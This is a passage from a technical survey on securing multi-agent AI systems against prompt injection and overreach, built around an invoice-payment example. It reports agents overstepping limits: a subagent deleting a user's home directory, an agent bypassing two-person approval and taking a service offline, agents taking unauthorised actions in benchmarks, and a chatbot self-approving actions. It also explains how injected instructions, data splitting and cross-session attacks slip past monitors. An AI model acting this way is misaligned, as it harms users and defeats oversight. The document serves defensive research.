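| Test and model | Attacks that succeeded | User's tasks completed under attack | Loss on tasks without an attack |
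|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | 75.7% → 75.0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% → 8.6% | 74.1% → 62.2% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% → 0% | 73.0% → 65.4% | 5.9 points |

Some of the attacks that still worked on GPT-4o only made the model write a certain reply, which a monitor on tool calls can't prevent. Others used a tool-call argument that the policy didn't protect, or arrived through an unlabelled field.

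The figures for tasks completed under attack can mislead because, as *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out, some AgentDojo attacks overwrite information that the user's task needs. In one, the attacker's text replaces the bill that the agent is supposed to pay, so the agent couldn't complete the task under any defence. The losses on tasks without an attack are a better guide to how much the monitor hinders the agent's work. A loss of 3 to 12 points is tolerable for a firm that can send the refused payments to a person.

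The policies matter at least as much as the mechanism. The designers wrote them from the benchmark's tool descriptions and user tasks, then froze them before the tests. They didn't tailor the policies to particular attacks, but they knew every task in advance, which Mara's policy author wouldn't. For comparison, they ran Progent, a monitor whose policies the model writes as it works. With GPT-4o, it completed only 59.6% of the tasks under attack, often failing because its policies didn't cover a legitimate value. Someone writing a policy for unfamiliar work may well get results closer to that.

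### Stronger attackers and missing routes

Most of the models in these tests are small or old. The largest in the DelegateGuard tests were open models with about 70 billion parameters, used in a brief supporting check, and the AgentCap results come from single runs on GPT-4o and on GPT-5.4 with its reasoning turned off. A stronger model can't get a forbidden call allowed through persuasion, which has no effect on the monitor. But it may be better at finding a harmful call that the policy allows, and neither evaluation measures that.

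In *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga (2026) kept the model's own resistance to attacks out of the results by assuming it had none and inserting the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate call. Muruaga's monitor, which also limits combinations of actions, stopped every attempt to steal data in the four AgentDojo settings. The success rate of attempts to manipulate records, such as changing a scheduled payment, fell from 90.5% to 12.1%. Of the 609 attacks, 18 got past the monitor, and 14 of those used the same type of action as the user's own task. The monitor reduced task completion by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve some actions, and by 13.9 when nobody could.

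This method still uses the benchmark's fixed attacks. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rewrite each attack up to six times, the only feedback being whether the previous version had worked. Against PIGuard, a filter that looks for injected instructions, the success rate on GPT-4o-mini rose from 0 to 28%. Defences that restrict actions or track where data came from held up much better, and Progent let through 7.7%. AgentCap restricts actions and tracks sources, so it would probably do fairly well, but it wasn't among the ten defences tested.

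Ma and colleagues also found that attacks succeed more often when the user leaves the agent more to work out. Their example of a partly specified task is paying a bill whose amount and payee are in a file, which is almost exactly what Mara asked for.

Both systems also assume that every action passes through the monitor. *Kairos* (2026) points out that a monitor placed where the agent calls its tools detects only the actions that the agent declares. If the agent runs a script, the monitor detects the request to run it but not the network connection that the script opens. The *Kairos* design instead puts the monitor at the host computer's input and output, and isolates the agent so that it has no other channel.

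A monitor's coverage is easy to overestimate. *Governed MCP* (2026), which puts the monitor in an operating system's kernel, first reported that the monitor covered all 123 routes from agents to the system. It withdrew that claim after a new count found 59 routes, of which the monitor covered 43. Of the other 16, ten led to nothing that needed protection, but six could store or fetch data or pass messages unchecked. Neither *DelegateGuard* nor *AgentCap* reports a count of this kind for a complete agent with a shell and a browser.

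### Three payers with one budget

Suppose Mara now has several invoices from the same supplier and wants to spend at most 500 euros on them in total. The orchestrator starts three payers and gives each a grant for "at most 500 euros". No payer's grant exceeds the orchestrator's own, so a check that compares each grant only with its parent's passes all three, even though the payers can spend 1,500 euros together.

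Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, proves that agents who each check only their own spending can't protect a shared budget. With 10 units available, two agents may each validly spend 6, and neither can see that the total is 12. The two main remedies are to send all spending through one meter, such as a shared `make_payment`, or to have the orchestrator divide the budget into parts that add up to the whole, such as 200, 200 and 100 euros. With a divided budget, the payers needn't stay in contact, but none of them can pay a bill for 430 euros, even if the others have spent nothing.

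Telling agents the running total does not reliably keep them within a shared limit. Heng gave teams of three agents a task with a shared limit of 20 commands. They exceeded the limit in all five runs, using about three times their allowance. When the agents could see the live count, they still exceeded it in four runs out of five. When the software kept the count and refused the 21st command, they never exceeded it. Five runs is a small sample, but the last result doesn't depend on sample size because the software made a 21st command impossible.

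Several systems leave the sum open:

- DelegateGuard has neither amounts nor call counts, so it can't limit the payers' total at all.
- AgentCap lets a child's token cover as many calls as its parent's, and the paper gives no rule for the sum over several children. By the published rules, a token for one payment could become three tokens for one payment each.
- Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, describes signed tokens with a spending limit that can only fall along the chain. The limit applies to each token separately, and Prakash explicitly leaves the running total to the software that runs the agents.
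- Muruaga has each child start with its parent's past spending already counted against it. The proof follows a single line from parent to child. Three siblings that start together would inherit the same figure, so they also need one running total.

Other designs divide the parent agent's budget among its subagents. *Agent Contracts* (2026) requires the subagents' budgets to add up to no more than the parent's, and reports no violations in 50 trials. In one trial, though, the software stopped an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens only after it had used 56,000, so a limit on allocation doesn't help much if the software measures spending too late. *Token Budgets* (2026), which collects 63 incidents of agents overrunning their budgets, uses the programming language Rust to make a budget that a program can split but not copy. If a programmer tries to spend the original after splitting it, the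 code won't compile.

*Concordat* (2026) also subtracts a child's allowance from its parent's. An earlier version accepted negative amounts, so a parent could give a child minus 100 and increase its own allowance by 100.

A shared meter is the more flexible choice when the agents can reach it. *FactGate* (2026), which limits how much data agents may see, uses one ledger for all the descendants of a task and counts a fact only once if two of them request it. *AESP* (2026), which limits payments, combines both remedies. It reserves each child's limit from what the parent has left and also charges every payment by the child to the parent.

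Even a correctly divided budget can fail when a message goes missing. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, give an example that works like this for Mara:

1. She allows two payments, and the orchestrator gives one each to payers A and B.
2. B makes its payment.
3. A sends its payment to the bank, but the reply gets lost.
4. The orchestrator waits, assumes that A has failed, and gives A's payment to B.
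5. B pays again. Then A's original payment goes through.

The bank has now made three payments on a grant for two, although every calculation looked right at the time. Zhu and Wang propose counting A's payment against the budget until the bank confirms either that it made the payment or that it no longer can. If the bank never answers, the orchestrator must treat that money as spent. They prove that this keeps spending within the budget under stated assumptions. It also did so in simulations of crashes, repeated messages and network failures, but they did not test it with a real bank.

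They also prove that the parties must choose one of the two remedies to handle a network break, either dividing the budget beforehand or waiting until they can reach the meter again. If an undivided payment remains available on both sides of the break, each side may spend it, because neither can tell whether the other already has.

All of Mara's payments go to one bank, so the bank is the natural place for the meter. Until the bank offers one, `make_payment` is an adequate substitute because it never restores the allowance for a payment whose reply was lost.

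## When permitted actions combine into harm

A meter can limit payments because they add up to a total, but many harmful combinations of actions have no total to limit. Suppose Mara asks her agents to check the payroll file for errors and to email the supplier a question about an invoice. Each job is harmless and needs one permission, but an agent with both permissions can email everyone's salaries to the supplier.

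Splitting payroll access and email access between two subagents doesn't prevent a leak if the subagents can exchange messages. A payroll agent that can't send email can copy the salaries into a message to a mail agent that can't open the payroll file, and the mail agent can send them out, even though neither agent's permissions could be much narrower.

Agents can also split up the data itself. *Deny Without Disabling* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) divided protected records among several agents so that no single message contained a whole record. Another agent could then join the pieces and propose sending the record to someone who shouldn't have it. A monitor that checked the pieces one at a time let through 413 of 480 forbidden proposals. A monitor that checked them together let through none, and it allowed just as many legitimate uses (459 of 480). The pieces were designed to pass the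 separate checks, so these figures don't measure how often this happens in ordinary work. When models wrote the messages themselves, a forbidden record was reassembled in 3 of 60 cases.

Sometimes an agent can infer a secret that none of its sources contains. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an assistant that discovers an undisclosed relationship by combining a person's calendar, location, email and contacts.

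Even a rare leak matters if people use the agents often enough. *OMNI-LEAK* (2026), which tested orchestrated agents with access controls on their database, calculates that if one attempt in 500 succeeds, a company of 100 people could leak sensitive data within five days. The five-day figure corresponds to one attempt per person per day.

### Rules about what has already happened

One remedy is for the monitor to consider earlier actions when deciding whether to allow a new one. The Agentic Principal Chain (APC), the monitor that Muruaga tested on compromised agents, keeps a single history for the whole session, covering the orchestrator and every subagent below it. The payroll agent's read can therefore be a reason to refuse the mail agent's later attempt to send.

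Each agent has a scope with four parts. When an agent delegates, the software combines its scope with the scope of the subagent's role, in an operation called the meet:

| Part of the scope | Orchestrator | Mail role | What the mail agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Payroll, invoices, mailbox | Invoices, mailbox, calendar | Invoices, mailbox |
| Action types | Read, write, delete, send outside | Read, delete, send outside | Read, delete, send outside |
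| Classes of data | Internal, confidential | Internal | Internal |
| Prohibited pairs | Read + send outside | Read + delete | Both pairs |

The meet of the two scopes keeps only the resources, actions and data classes that both contain, but it keeps every prohibition from either one. A subagent therefore can't gain permissions or lose prohibitions.

The part of the check that deals with combinations is short:

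```
function combination_allowed(action, session):
    for each (a, b) in prohibited pairs:
        if action.type is one of them
           and session.history contains the other: refuse
    for each sequence in prohibited sequences:
        if session.history followed by action.type
           contains the sequence in order: refuse
    allow
```

Rules against longer sequences of actions can catch attacks in which no pair of actions looks suspicious. For example, an agent might read a confidential file, write its contents into a harmless-looking document and send that document to a colleague. A firm can hardly ban agents from reading and writing in the same session, but it can ban them from reading, writing and sending in that order. The ban applies even if the agent takes other actions in between.

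### Two theorems and their assumptions

Muruaga proves two results about this design. One of them, Blast Radius Monotonicity, concerns how much damage an agent can do at each level of delegation. Administrators give each resource a score from 0 to 1, based on how many people it affects, how hard damage would be to undo and how sensitive it is. In Muruaga's illustration, a calendar entry scores 0.14, a shared team document 0.40, a customer's personal record 0.72 and a production database 0.88. An agent can reach the resources in its scope whose scores fit within its remaining budget.

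By the theorem, a child can never reach a resource that its parent can't. This holds because the meet never adds a resource, the child's ceiling is never higher than the parent's, and whatever the parent has already used counts against the child. Under the suggested default, each child's ceiling is 70% of its parent's. If the orchestrator has a ceiling of 0.9 and has used nothing, its subagent's ceiling is 0.63, which covers the team document but not the customer record or the database. The theorem depends on consistent scores and on software that carries the used budget down the chain.

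Composition Soundness deals with the payroll leak. Assume that every forbidden outcome requires at least one particular pair of action types, and that the list of prohibited pairs includes such a pair for each outcome. Then no series of allowed actions can produce a forbidden outcome. Such a series would have to include both actions in a listed pair, but the monitor checks each action against the history, so it would have refused the second.

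Like `make_payment`, the monitor must handle one request at a time. The list must also stay fixed during the session. The proof also assumes that somebody has thought of every harmful pair. This is the hardest condition to meet, and assuming it is the main reason the proof is only a few lines long.

### What happens when a pair is missing

Muruaga measured the cost of an incomplete list on the InjecAgent attacks:

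| Prohibited pairs | Data theft that succeeded | Direct harm that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 100% | 100% |
| Complete list | 0% | 60.4% |
| One pair removed | 39.9% | 82.0% |

Direct harm stays high even with the complete list because those attacks need only one permitted action, such as a payment to the wrong person. Stopping them requires limits on the action's values, like those in `make_payment`.

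Misclassifying a tool has much the same effect as leaving out a pair. In another benchmark, attacks got through using two tools, DataExfiltrationTool and DataExportTool, because the test's classifier had labeled both "write" instead of "send outside".

In Muruaga's test on compromised agents, the success rate of destructive attacks fell from 38.6% to 4.0%. Eighteen attacks got past the monitor, and four of them deleted files. Those four worked because Muruaga's list lacked the pair "read + delete".

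Without an approver, task completion fell by an average of 13.9 points, with a drop of 18.8 points on the banking tasks but only 4.0 on the travel tasks.

An attacker can also split the attack across sessions, because APC's history ends with each session. In Muruaga's tests, an attack that read data in one session and sent it in another succeeded. If the payroll agent saves the salaries to long-term memory on Monday, and the software loads that memory automatically on Tuesday, Tuesday's history contains no read. Muruaga acknowledges this gap, and closing it would require a record that lasts across sessions.

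### Labels that travel with the data

APC's history records that an agent read something, but not whether it was the payroll or a public price list. Information-flow control attaches that information to the data as labels. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), the labels record who may read the data and whether it comes from a trusted source.

When software combines two pieces of data, the result's label carries the restrictions of both. If only Mara and her accountant may read the payroll, while they and the supplier may read the invoice, then only Mara and the accountant may read a summary of both. If either piece is untrusted, the summary is untrusted too. As long as the label stays attached, a monitor can block an email that would send the summary to the supplier, however many agents have handled it.

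CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, uses such labels. Its name stands for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", but its "capabilities" are labels on data values, not references that permit the use of a resource. The software can refuse an action because of a label.

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how CaMeL divides an agent in two. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program, but never reads the untrusted material. A quarantined model reads that material but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program and keeps track of the labels. If Mara wants to tell the supplier's contact when she will pay, and the contact's address is on the invoice, the program might be:

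```
invoice = read_document("invoice 88")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find the contact's address in: "
                                + invoice, EmailAddress)
send_email(address, "We will pay on Friday")
```

Suppose the invoice contains a hidden instruction to send the firm's files to an attacker.

1. The interpreter reads the invoice and stores the text in `invoice`, with a label recording that it came from an outside document. The planning model doesn't see the text, so the instruction can't make it add a fourth line.
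2. The quarantined model reads the instruction and may obey it, but it can only return something in the form of an email address. It returns the attacker's address. Because `address` depends on `invoice`, the interpreter gives it the same untrusted label.
3. Before sending the email, the interpreter runs a policy function on the call, its arguments and their labels. If the policy requires a trusted recipient, the interpreter refuses.

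Without that policy, the attacker would receive the sentence about Friday, but not any files. Separating the models protects the plan, and the labels protect the values it uses.

The policy would also refuse an honest address from the invoice, so Mara would need to have the address in the firm's own records.

CaMeL normally checks each call as it comes up. *CaMeLoT* also checks the whole program before it runs, using rules about the order of calls as well as labels. For example, a rule might require an agent to get approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. If some path through the program breaks a rule, the checker returns that path and the planning model can try again. The checker may reject some safe programs because it simplifies loops.

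### Letting the planner look at some of the data

A CaMeL program can handle only the situations that its planning model anticipated. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, instead keeps the ordinary agent loop. When a tool returns untrusted text, the software stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can open the variable, pass it to another tool, or have a quarantined model examine it. If the planner opens it, the whole conversation becomes untrusted, and the software refuses consequential actions from then on.

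A quarantined model can also answer a narrow question. For example, Mara's planner might accept only a yes or no on whether the invoice matches the order. The supplier's text can make the answer wrong, but one bit can't hold an instruction. A policy may therefore treat a yes-or-no answer more leniently than a sentence.

With its policies on, FIDES allowed no genuine prompt injections on AgentDojo, against 152 for an ordinary agent. It completed fewer of the harmless tasks, as these results with GPT-4o show:

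| Tasks completed, no attack | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with label policies | FIDES with label policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Some of these failures are deliberate, because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, which the policy forbids. Others happened because GPT-4o confused its variables. A stronger model, o1, raised the travel result from 41% to 68%.

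FIDES controls where data goes but not everything someone could infer from the agent's behaviour. If the agent emails the supplier only when the payroll contains an error, the email reveals something about the payroll, whatever its text. Costa and colleagues allow such leaks because preventing them would rule out too many useful tasks.

### When each agent is safe and the team isn't

Running CaMeL in every agent does not make a chain of agents safe. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a team with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, all protected by CaMeL. A user asked the team to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. The database contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outside address as well.

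The database agent and the orchestrator kept to their plans, but the orchestrator's program put the summary, with the hidden instruction, into its message to the notification agent. That agent treated the message as a request from its user, so its planning model read the instruction and wrote a program that also sent the email. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering because untrusted data becomes a trusted instruction when it passes from one agent to another.

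Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each call between agents one channel for instructions and another for data. For Mara, the difference would look like this:

```
# Unsafe: the summary becomes part of the instruction
mail_agent("Send this to the accountant: " + summary)

# multi-CaMeL: the summary travels separately, with its label
mail_agent("Send the attached summary to the accountant",
           {"summary": summary})
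```

The interpreter rejects the first call because its instruction depends on a tool's output. Over 949 attacks on each model, the success rates were:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

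The benchmark's fixed attacks are too weak to show much about the newest models, which mostly resisted them without help. The test also used no policies on labels, so it measured whether attackers could change the agents' plans, not whether an unchanged plan could leak data.

The drop in task completion seems to be shrinking as models improve. On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, running CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Adding the separate channels lowered the rate for those two models by less than one more point.

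The guarantee depends on the interpreter tracking every influence on a value, and the current interpreter misses some. Suppose a program sets `reply` to "Thank you" and changes it only if a document contains the word "confidential". If the word isn't there, `reply` keeps its trusted label, although its value now reveals that the word is absent. Multi-CaMeL also assumes that each agent has one parent and that agents communicate only through calls and replies, so its proof doesn't cover agents that share a notes file.

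In *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture*, Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026) examine shared files in coding agents. If one agent is allowed to read a secret and write to the workspace, and another is allowed to read the workspace and use the network, together they can leak the secret. The researchers' monitor labels each file with the origin of its contents and keeps that label when the second agent opens the file. It stopped all 12 five-step attacks in their tests and refused none of 12 harmless jobs. An idealised policy that judged each action separately missed four of the attacks. A cruder safeguard, which recorded only whether the agent had encountered untrusted data, refused ten of the harmless jobs. The tests are few and the monitor's designers wrote them, but they show that a monitor's accuracy depends heavily on how detailed its labels are.

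The record of where data came from can also become too scattered for a monitor to reconstruct. When Zhang and colleagues spread a record over nearly all the agents in a team, their monitor couldn't connect the pieces in 19 of 168 cases, even though every piece was still available, and it let those proposals go ahead. A monitor that refused them would have been safer but would also have stopped legitimate work.

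Paraphrasing makes tracking harder still. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai and Wen, 2026) describes a system that tracks data by its meaning, its influence on decisions and its storage in memory between sessions. On 400 scenarios, the system found more data flows than a FIDES-style tracker. But it analyses records after the event, so it can report a leak to Mara but can't prevent it.

### False refusals and the work of writing rules

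| | History rules (APC) | Data labels (CaMeL, FIDES) |
|---|---|---|
| What the software records | The types of action so far | Where each value came from and who may read it |
| A typical false refusal | Emailing the supplier after reading a public price list | Emailing "Thank you" after the model has read the payroll |
| What somebody must write | A class for each tool and a list of bad combinations | Labels for each data source and a policy for each tool |
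| How Mara permits an exception | She declares a task that needs both actions | She approves one call or changes the data's label |

The "Thank you" email fails because nobody can tell which parts of its context the model used. The safe assumption is that it used everything, so whatever it writes after reading the payroll gets the payroll's label. As a result, labels spread through a team and block more and more work, a problem known as label creep.

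*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulates how labels spread through differently connected teams, without using language models. The share of tool calls that became sensitive was about 5 percentage points higher when an orchestrator relayed every message than when agents could contact each other directly. Keeping the sensitive tools with a few agents helped, as did adding more agents to the team. But no layout removed the problem, and direct links give the monitor more connections to watch. A narrow direct link, such as one that carries only an amount from Mara's reader to her payer, avoids some of this trade-off.

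History rules take less preparation than labels. For AgentDojo's office setting, Muruaga needed eight action classes, seven pairs and eight longer sequences to cover 32 tools. The banking setting needed five pairs and three sequences. Some labels already exist, such as the list of readers in a document's sharing settings. CaMeL's planner also needs each tool's output format in advance, because it writes code for data it hasn't seen.

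The evidence doesn't show which approach stops more attacks. On InjecAgent, Muruaga's rules let through 29.2% of all attacks, and a simple label tracker let through 29.5%. The tracker did much worse on the benchmark with the misfiled tools, but the tracker tested was a simplified simulation of another team's system.

A tool that combines several actions can defeat both history rules and label checks. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, describe a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it in one call. A history rule has no pair of calls to match, and a label check before the call finds nothing sensitive yet. Before deciding whether to run the call, their monitor, APPA, adds the label the tool is expected to produce.

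### Sharing what ought to be shared

Mara will sometimes want to send confidential information outside the firm, such as the payroll to the tax office. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) distinguishes declassification, which releases chosen secrets, from endorsement, which lets the agent treat chosen outside material as trusted.

Under APC, a task that explicitly authorises both reading and sending outside lifts the ban on combining the two for that session. Mara can then send the payroll to the tax office, but the ban no longer stops a misled agent from sending it to the supplier. Other limits on resources and intent still apply, as do the bans on longer sequences, which a task can't lift. With labels, she can add the tax office to the payroll's permitted readers and leave the supplier off.

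How often the agent has to ask Mara depends on what she approves. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a harmless email that lists ten jobs. If the user endorses the email, the agent can do all ten without asking again. If she doesn't, it has to ask ten times. The paper's agent, Prudentia, builds on FIDES and takes the label rules into account when it plans. It needed up to 1.9 times fewer human interventions than FIDES. The danger of endorsement is that a user who overlooks an eleventh, malicious job in the email has endorsed that too.

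Kolluri and colleagues also argue that earlier tests made label systems look worse than they are. Those tests compared protected agents that had no human help with unprotected agents whose every action was allowed. In practice, many products ask a person before any consequential action, and labels can show which of those questions are unnecessary.

Prudentia leaves out declassification because whether to release a secret depends so much on the situation, and has the user approve each call instead. In APPA, an approval similarly covers one exact call, including its recipient and contents, and the payroll keeps its label afterwards. If Mara approves emailing the payroll to the tax office, a misled agent can't reuse her approval to send it to the supplier.

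APPA can also keep the main agent from picking up a restrictive label. A temporary child agent reads the payroll and returns one value from a fixed list, such as "errors found" or "no errors". The main agent can then keep writing to the supplier. An attacker who controls the child can still make it return the wrong value. In Kravchenko and colleagues' tests, APPA completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs.

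Zhang's Agent libOS also ties each release to one sender, recipient and message, and notes that it can't control what the recipient does next, a limit all these systems share. If the tax office forwards Mara's payroll to somebody else, her labels don't go with it.

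## Turning a request in ordinary language into a precise grant

None of the limits described so far can be better than the root grant it starts from, and one unnecessary sink in that grant let most attacks past DelegateGuard. But users like Mara type a sentence about what they want done instead of writing a grant. A person or a program then has to work out from that sentence which account the agents may pay, how much they may spend and what they may read.

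### What one sentence settles

Suppose that this month Mara leaves out the 500-euro limit and types only "Pay the supplier's invoice." The root grant needs a value for each of these fields:

| Field | What the sentence settles | Where the rest could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Action | A payment | Nothing more needed |
| Number of payments | One, by implication | Nothing more needed |
| Which invoice | Nothing, unless only one is unpaid | A question to Mara |
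| Payee's account | Nothing | A rule: the account in the firm's records |
| Amount | Whatever the invoice states | A rule: no more than the firm's order; a question above that |
| Account to pay from | Nothing | A default: the firm's main account |
| Expiry | Nothing | A default: the end of the day |
| What agents may read | The invoice, by implication | A default: also the order and the supplier's record |
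| Sinks | Nothing | A default: the bank and Mara |
| Further delegation | Nothing | A default: allowed, with one shared total |

The firm can choose most of these defaults once and reuse them for every invoice. The amount is harder to set because, as with AgentCap, it comes only from an outsider's document. If the firm keeps no record of its orders, Mara has to check the amount herself or accept a general cap.

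Some of her wishes have no field. She wouldn't want to pay for goods that arrived broken, or pay a bill she had already settled by card. She would say so if anyone asked, but she can't list every such exception in advance.

Even a clear task may not have a single smallest grant. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish for their services. On Microsoft Graph, which connects programs to Microsoft's services, 29.8 to 33.3% of tasks had more than one minimal grant, and the competing grants always allowed different operations. The figure for Google was 3.2%. Ranking grants by risk level often doesn't settle which one to choose. Microsoft's scale, for example, gives the same level to a grant that reaches 355 endpoints (separate operations that a service offers) and one that reaches 11.

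### The instruction to the payer

The orchestrator then writes a sentence of its own, such as "Pay invoice 88 from the supplier, 430 euros, today." This looks more precise than Mara's request, but most of the added detail didn't come from her:

| Field | In the instruction | Who decided it |
|---|---|---|
| Which invoice | Invoice 88 | Mara, if she picked it; otherwise the orchestrator |
| Number of payments | One, by implication | Mara |
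| Amount | 430 euros | The supplier, through the reader's report |
| Date | Today | The orchestrator |
| Payee's account | Missing | Nobody yet |
| What to do if the payment fails | Missing | Nobody yet |

A payment capability that already fixes the account and a cap would set those limits, and the instruction would only guide how the payer uses the capability.

Even a restriction that the user states explicitly can be lost as agents delegate work to subagents. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 600 office tasks with no attacker. In one task, the user asks the agents to check pending vendor payments and draft a batch, but forbids them to issue or post anything before she approves, even though they have the tools to do so. A single agent took forbidden actions in at most 1% of tasks. Teams with one level of supervisors did so in 2.7%, and teams with three levels in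 19.8%. The deeper teams also had more agents and more hand-overs, so depth alone may not explain the increase.

Xu and colleagues then compared two remedies. Checking each call against the user's original request reduced forbidden actions with every model they tried and lowered task completion by only 1.6 percentage points overall. Passing down a policy that could only get narrower along the chain blocked up to 54.5% of the necessary calls and lowered completion by up to 36.3 points.

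That result is awkward for capability designs, which also narrow authority at each step. It probably occurs because an agent can't restore authority that an agent above it removed by mistake. A capability system therefore needs to let the payer ask the orchestrator for authority it lacks.

Sometimes the user's request does set a clear limit, but the agent has broader access and no software enforces the limit. Xu and colleagues recount that in July 2026 a user asked OpenAI's Codex to clean up one project folder, and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI traced this to an agent with access to the whole file system. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case at Amazon. An agent assigned to fix a bug inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed a rule that two people must approve production changes, and took a cloud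 service offline for about thirteen hours.

### How often agents exceed a request

In October 2026, Zhang, Li and colleagues introduced AuthorizationBench in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*. The benchmark measures how often agents do things their user didn't authorise. They expanded 44 documented cases into 286 tasks, each of which specifies the user's instruction, what counts as finishing, and particular actions that would exceed the user's authorisation. In one task, the user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, and the agent also posts the user's sensitive code there.

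They ran every task with four models, at low and high reasoning effort, in three agent frameworks, for a total of 24 configurations and 6,864 runs. Agents went outside their authorization in 19.2% of the runs, ranging from 10.5% to 26.6% across configurations.

| Comparison | Runs outside authorization |
|---|---|
| Low against high reasoning effort | 19.3% against 19.1% |
| Ordinary pressure against malicious injection | 23.5% against 17.6% |
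| Overstepping would cause direct harm, against no direct harm | 17.9% against 20.8% (not a significant difference) |
| Agent consulted the user before finishing, against not | 14.0% against 21.6% |

The test environment left the forbidden actions technically possible in order to see whether agents would hold back by themselves. The 19.2% therefore doesn't predict how often an agent with a narrow grant would cause trouble. An agent that can only read the forum can't post there, even if it tries. However, the judges counted only the actions listed for each task, so they may have missed other ways of overstepping.

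Ordinary pressure misled agents more than attacks did. It came through channels such as messages, files and notes from earlier work, and contained no malicious text for a filter to catch. More reasoning didn't help overall, which suggests the agents' difficulty isn't mainly a lack of time to think.

The result for consulting the user is encouraging but doesn't prove that asking was the cause. The agents chose when to ask, so those that asked may simply have been more cautious. The link did remain after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, framework, effort and subject area. Their simulated user also refused every excessive proposal, which real people don't do.

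### When to ask, and what people answer

In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) separates four things an agent can do when it reaches a decision: act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. An agent asks for a missing fact when it says "Which of these two invoices do you mean?" and for permission when it says "May I pay more than the order allows?" Mara might have to answer the second question even if the agent knows every fact.

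The benchmark has 156 short scenarios, many of them in pairs that differ in one respect. In one pair, a user asks an agent to clean up generated files, and the agent either moves one to the trash, where it can be restored for 30 days, or deletes it permanently. Three computer science students labelled every scenario. All three agreed on 79, two agreed on another 70, and the remaining seven had no majority. When the user had asked for something narrower than the proposed action, the students still voted to go ahead 52.8% of the time, while the models were much stricter. If careful people disagree about what a request permits, a program that interprets it can't match all of their judgments.

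All ten models also asked for permission less often when carrying out tasks than when Pochampally showed them a proposed action and asked what to do. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask 47.5% of the time when shown the action, but it stopped to ask the user in only 4.2% of runs when it had to do the same tasks with tools. The two tests differed in several ways, so the cause isn't clear, but it seems unwise to let the agent alone decide when to ask Mara. Software can instead send her a question whenever a call falls outside the grant.

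The wording of the question also affects whether the agent acts on a plain "yes". The agent acted in 97.5% of cases (117 of 120) after a simple request for permission, 75% after a question that mixed permission with a request for information, and 33.3% after a question about timing. An approval window should therefore show Mara one exact action.

She may still approve it without much thought, as Claude Code's users tended to do when prompts accumulated. People without a technical background don't seem to be better protected. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who weren't software professionals supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Some participants approved each action, some had a model review the actions, and some set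 rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

The standing rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving each action and 14.5 points less than the model's review. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision. They approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead under standing rules. Some may have been happy with an extra action they hadn't requested. Even so, people weren't more selective when they saw fewer prompts, so fatigue can't be the whole problem.

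Commercial products mostly either ask users many permission questions or have a model answer them. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five agents in May and June 2026. Claude's chatbot sometimes approved actions itself, such as creating an email draft, even when set to "Needs approval". Users could prevent this only by removing the tool. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action covered by a permission setting.

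### Four ways to derive a grant

| Method | What Mara does | What it settles well | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | Chooses "pay an invoice" | Sinks, number of payments, where to find the payee's account | Unusual tasks have no template |
| Choosing an object | Picks the invoice from a list | Which invoice, and which supplier | It doesn't settle the amount or the purpose |
| Confirmation | Checks a completed grant | Mistakes that she can recognise | She may approve without reading |
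| Policy written by a model | Types a sentence | Tasks that nobody planned for | The model may guess wrong |

Choosing an object works like a file picker, since Mara's click both identifies the invoice and permits its use. These methods work well together. Mara could pick the invoice, a template could fill in the firm's defaults, and a window could show her the result.

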